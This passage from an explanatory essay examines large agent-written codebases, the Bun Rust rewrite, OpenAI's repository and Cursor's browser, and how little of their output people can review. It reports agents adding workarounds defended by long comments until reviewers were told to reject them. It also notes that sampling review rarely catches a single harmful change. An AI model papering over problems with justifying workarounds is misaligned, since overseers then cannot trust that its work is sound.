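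He responded by keeping the new code as close to the old as possible, even where this made it less idiomatic Rust. Before the agents wrote anything, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude saved the conclusions as a guide. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes a rule from the guide requiring agents to leave a note wherever they had to rearrange the code, so that later readers wouldn't be confused.

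Two other agents reviewed each change. When agents began adding workarounds with long comments to justify them, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He says anybody who understands the Zig code can understand the Rust version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but he also published short matching passages from both versions, which look very similar. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed.

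### Where the order came from

In each project, people set much of the structure. OpenAI's engineers chose the layers and the golden principles, Carlini designed the tests, Cursor's researchers assigned the roles, and Sumner decided that the new Bun should resemble the old one. People also decided what the documents and checks should achieve, though agents wrote many of them.

As with the C compiler, the agents' need for workable code wasn't enough to make them produce it. OpenAI's agents still left a day's worth of cleanup every week, and Cursor's agents built an architecture they couldn't extend. This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which agents' code usually got worse as they extended it. polyglotfacto, a programmer commenting on Cursor's browser on Hacker News, thinks people need to decide what makes sense at every level of the design and have agents fill in only slight variations.

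But agents' needs did influence the code indirectly. OpenAI's team adopted strict layers because its agents worked better with them, and most of those rules happen to suit people too. This is a version of the dependence argument in which the owner notices the problems messy code causes and imposes rules to reduce them. Agents may also come to need less help, since Lopopolo told Latent Space that newer models had become better at proposing useful structures themselves. A team could test this by removing the rules from a copy of its repository and seeing whether a new model kept the code in order.

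### More code than people can read

Reading the C compiler at 400 lines an hour would take 250 hours, however clear each file was. The table uses the same speed for other code. The weekly figures are for Cursor users and come from Gergely's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*.

| Code | Lines | Hours to read at 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Basic renderer by one engineer and one agent | 20,000 | 50 |
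| OpenAI's repository after five months | about 1 million | 2,500 |
| Bun's rewrite | about 1 million | 2,500 |
| Cursor's browser | over 3 million | over 7,500 |
| A median Cursor user's code in a week | 700 | just under 2 |
| A 90th-percentile user's code in a week | 9,000 | 22.5 |
| A top 1% user's code in a week | 30,000 to 40,000 | 75 to 100 |

At about 400 lines an hour, three engineers working 40 hours a week would need about 21 weeks to read OpenAI's repository, roughly as long as the agents took to write it. The average merged change added about 670 lines, which would take 100 minutes to read. At 3.5 changes a day, each engineer would have to read for nearly six hours a day. At 70 changes a week, each would have to read for more than 23 hours every working day if the changes stayed the same size. People review the clean-up changes in under a minute, which is enough time to read about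 seven lines, so those changes must be either very small or barely read.

Bun's agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. Reading the code as fast as the agents produced it would have taken 195 people. Sumner read a lot of it next to the original and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching mistakes.

Most programmers don't work at this scale, and the median Cursor user could read a week's generated code in an afternoon. But in a JetBrains (2026) survey, over 15,000 professional developers said that agents had entirely written, on average, about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. Pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for merging, are also growing. Cursor reports that their median size has more than doubled since January 2026.

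People seem to be checking less of this code. Hyrax (2026), citing a report by Cursor, says that the share of agents' changes committed without a separate manual acceptance step rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% on 16 May. Some developers may have read those changes later, and some may have clicked "accept" on other changes without reading them. Amplifying looked at 230 agent-written pull requests merged into the more significant public repositories in May and early June. It found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them, though the person who started the agent may have read the code first.

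Many developers sometimes skip these checks even though they don't fully trust the code. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing.

Reading a sample, as Lopopolo does, is a good way to find mistakes that agents make often. It is much worse at finding a single harmful change, since somebody who reads one change in 20 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. A clear structure can improve those odds. If automatic checks guarantee that only one part of a program can handle payments, a reviewer worried about theft can read that part in full and skip most of the rest.
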